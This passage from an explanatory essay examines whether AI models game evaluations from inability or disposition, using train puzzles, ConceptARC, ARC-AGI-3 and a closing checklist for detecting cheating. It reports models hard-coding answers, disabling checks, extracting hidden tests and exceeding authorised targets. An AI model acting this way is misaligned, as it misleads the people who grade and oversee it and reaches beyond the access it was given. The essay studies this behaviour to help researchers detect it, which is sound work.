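| A train goes east if it has a red car | Correct | Correct |
| train0 goes east | Correct | Wrong, because no train has that name |

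The model answers only once, and a program checks the answer against both versions. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it works for the original trains but not for the renamed ones. They tested each model on 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows some of the results. "Automatic grading" means outcome-based reinforcement learning with a program as the grader. The researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

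| Model | Trained with automatic grading | Hardest puzzles solved | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Yes | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Yes | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Yes | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | Yes | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo 3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | No | 7% | 0 |
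| GPT-4.5 | No | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | No | 1% | 0 |

Inability alone does not explain these shortcuts. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 solved almost none of the hardest puzzles but never listed trains instead of giving a rule. GPT-5 nano listed trains on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, but it solved 99 percent of the easiest ones without shortcuts. It can therefore find a general rule from examples, even if it could not find more complicated rules.

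GPT-5 mini solved more of the hardest puzzles when it reasoned for longer, but it also took more shortcuts. The extra reasoning apparently helped it find both rules and ways around them. OLMo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning than OLMo 3, took 13 shortcuts while OLMo 3 took none, though 13 is a small number.

The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano gives more support to the missing-intelligence explanation. Helff and colleagues suggest that smaller models understand the task's purpose less well, while larger ones use shortcuts mainly as a deliberate fallback. This fits poorly with their claim elsewhere that the behaviour is "not a failure of understanding". Their check covers only final answers, so it cannot show whether GPT-5 nano had lost track of the request for a rule or had detected that it had not found one.

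The researchers also trained two copies of a smaller OLMo model, one with the ordinary grader and one with a grader that renamed the trains. With the ordinary grader, the model's score for labelling the original trains began to rise above its score for the renamed ones about halfway through training, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming grader, the gap stayed close to zero. The two copies began with the same abilities, so the grader must have caused the different results. The experiment does not show whether the second copy would take shortcuts if it were later scored by a different flawed grader.

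An answer can pass the renaming check without being the intended rule. In the example, "a train goes east if it has no blue car" works before and after renaming, but it would give a different answer from the intended rule for a train with only green cars.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute looked for rules of this kind in a different set of puzzles, ConceptARC (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). ConceptARC has 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The researchers also asked the models to state their rules, then judged whether each rule captured the intended concept.

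When o3 received the grids as text and could use Python, it produced the right grid for 75.6 percent of the puzzles, compared with 73 percent for people. But about 27 percent of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's, although the researchers could not classify about a fifth of the rules people gave for right answers.

In one puzzle, the intended answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a rule that chose the least common colour or, if several tied, the one with the second-lowest code number. The rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, but only because of the arbitrary numbers assigned to the colours.

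This is closer to shortcut learning than to deliberate cheating, because the model had to find a rule that fitted the examples and did so. Beger and colleagues describe such rules as different from the ones people were meant to find, not as wrong. They also acknowledge that people saw pictures while the models saw numbers, and that people given the numbers might have used some of the same shortcuts.

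When the models were also shown pictures, their scores understated how well they understood the puzzles. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 percent of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5 and 5.8 percent. The models often found the rule but could not apply it, partly because they had trouble reading the grid's size from the picture.

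An unintended rule on one attempt also does not show that the model cannot find the intended one, because its answers vary between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 of the text puzzles three times, each model's rules fell into the same category all three times for only a little over half of the puzzles.

In another test, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in two related sets of puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "@". This should not affect a solver that reasons about the shapes. GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79 to 65 percent on the easier set and from 23 to 15 percent on the harder one. Some of its success therefore depended on the familiar digits, though most of its success on the easier set did not.

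More recent work suggests that models can represent a general operation without applying it reliably. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model got 63.5 percent of the test grids right, but no model got all ten right on more than 24 percent of the puzzles. Yet in the models' internal activity, puzzles that involved the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to cluster together, even if their rules were otherwise very different. This clustering does not prove that the models used information about the operation to choose their answers.

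### Chollet's view of skill and intelligence

ConceptARC is based on a test by the AI researcher François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence supports a more careful version of the missing-intelligence explanation. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a task is not by itself evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. The Decoder reports that Chollet compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

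A person who plays chess well must have used a general ability to learn it, because nobody is born knowing the game. A chess program can play well without that ability. Chollet concludes that no single skill demonstrates intelligence, unless the skill is learning a broad range of new tasks.

This is a good reason to be careful when interpreting successful repairs as well as shortcuts. An agent trained on thousands of leap-year bugs might fix the date function with little understanding of calendars. Someone who holds Chollet's view might add that the agent special-cases an unfamiliar bug because it has learned many particular repairs but not how to work out a new one.

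But a model may have learned the general rule and not use it, like the bird classifiers described earlier. GPT-5 nano found rules for easy puzzles and listed trains for hard ones. Chollet's definition concerns how efficiently a system learns, not what it does with its skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly notes that the definition applies whether or not a system sets its own goals. The paper also warns that Chollet's benchmarks may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

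The best models now also do very well on a test designed around Chollet's definition. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched in March, consists of unfamiliar games with no instructions or stated goals. At launch, people could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored 0.26 percent. About six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it had to rely on its own notes, and 99.9 percent when the software also preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the second setup, the model at its highest effort setting needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

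Astra's result on the ARC Prize games makes it hard to argue that such a model takes shortcuts because it can only repeat what it has memorised. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and are much simpler than the real world. In Hoang's chess experiment, an Astra model could not beat a very strong chess program without using an engine itself, but that failure is weak evidence about its general ability to learn new games.

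### What a clever exploit shows

An exploit is evidence of the skills it required, which may have little to do with the task. People sometimes treat an ingenious exploit as proof of general intelligence. But if an agent broke into the test server to change its score, that would show it was good at hacking, not that it could do a task such as counting the days in February.

GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to extract hidden tests and source code from METR's tasks, but The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that it scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The low score may partly reflect the software around the model, since that made a large difference to Astra's score. Still, skill at exploiting evaluations evidently does not guarantee skill at learning unfamiliar games. On Chollet's view, developers could even make a model good at exploits by accident, if they trained it on many tasks with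 flawed graders.

Many successful exploits are also crude. In one of CAISI's hacking tasks, GPT-4o was supposed to use a specific flaw to send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success. In a coding task, o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a check in the program fail, but it turned off the check instead. Neither exploit required the model to understand the flaw or bug.

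More impressive exploits, such as the attack on Hugging Face, can be evidence of broader ability. But even that attack does not show that any of the agents could have solved its assigned task.

In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This might suggest that better general reasoning reduces cheating, but the two models differ in much more than their ARC-AGI-3 scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

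### The AI proofs of 2026

The strongest version of the missing-intelligence explanation is that language models cheat because they cannot really reason. AI systems' 2026 results in mathematics and computer science are hard to reconcile with this claim. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, although the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes where the method came from.

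In October, Anthropic and OpenAI each posted a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Anthropic said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and credited GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas.

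A computer has checked the proofs for both OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and its refutation of the hypothesis. Such a check is much harder to exploit than a set of tests, because it verifies every step of an argument that covers all cases, while three tests of the date function cover only three. People mainly still need to confirm that the proved statement is the one they wanted.

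These results show that some AI systems can do very difficult original reasoning, but they don't show that every model that cheats can do it. Anthropic used an unreleased model and OpenAI used thousands of agents, while most of the evidence about cheating comes from single agents running on released models. GPT-6.2 Astra appears in both sets of evidence, but it rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests. A model that is good at mathematics may also still misjudge what a user wants. Researchers therefore need to test separately the narrower claim that a particular agent cheated because it could not do a particular task.

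### A checklist for interpreting a shortcut

Four changes to the task can help researchers judge what a shortcut implies about an agent's ability. Each change needs several runs, because one success or failure may be due to chance.

1. Close the loophole and run the task again. For the date function, this means hiding the tests and checking the result on dates the agent has not seen. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also recommends removing files that contain the answer and restricting internet access where the task does not need it. If the agent now repairs the function, inability does not explain the shortcut. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the new restrictions may have taken away something it legitimately needed.

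2. Leave the loophole open and ask for an honest solution. The instructions should say that the function must work for all dates and that hard-coded answers will not count. CAISI found that some of its own rules had been missing or ambiguous, and now tells agents that crashing a server without using the specified flaw will count as a failure. If the agent complies, that alone does not show that it had misunderstood the first request. If it can repair the function with the loophole closed but still special-cases the tests after a clear request, its disposition is the more likely cause.

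3. Change surface features that should not matter. The experimenter could rename the function and its variables, or use a different leap year, while keeping the bug equally difficult. A general repair should still work, and an agent that understands the bug should still be able to find one. If its success rate drops sharply, it was probably relying on familiar details, as GPT-5.2 partly did with the digits in its puzzles.

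4. Give credit for honest failure. The experimenter can include some bugs that are impossible to fix and tell the agent that a clear report of failure will score higher than a hard-coded answer. If the agent then reports that the function is still broken, it can recognise its own failure, and the earlier scoring may have discouraged it from saying so. If it still presents a special case as a repair, the experimenter can ask a separate copy whether the code works for other dates. A correct answer would suggest that the agent could tell the difference but did not act on it.
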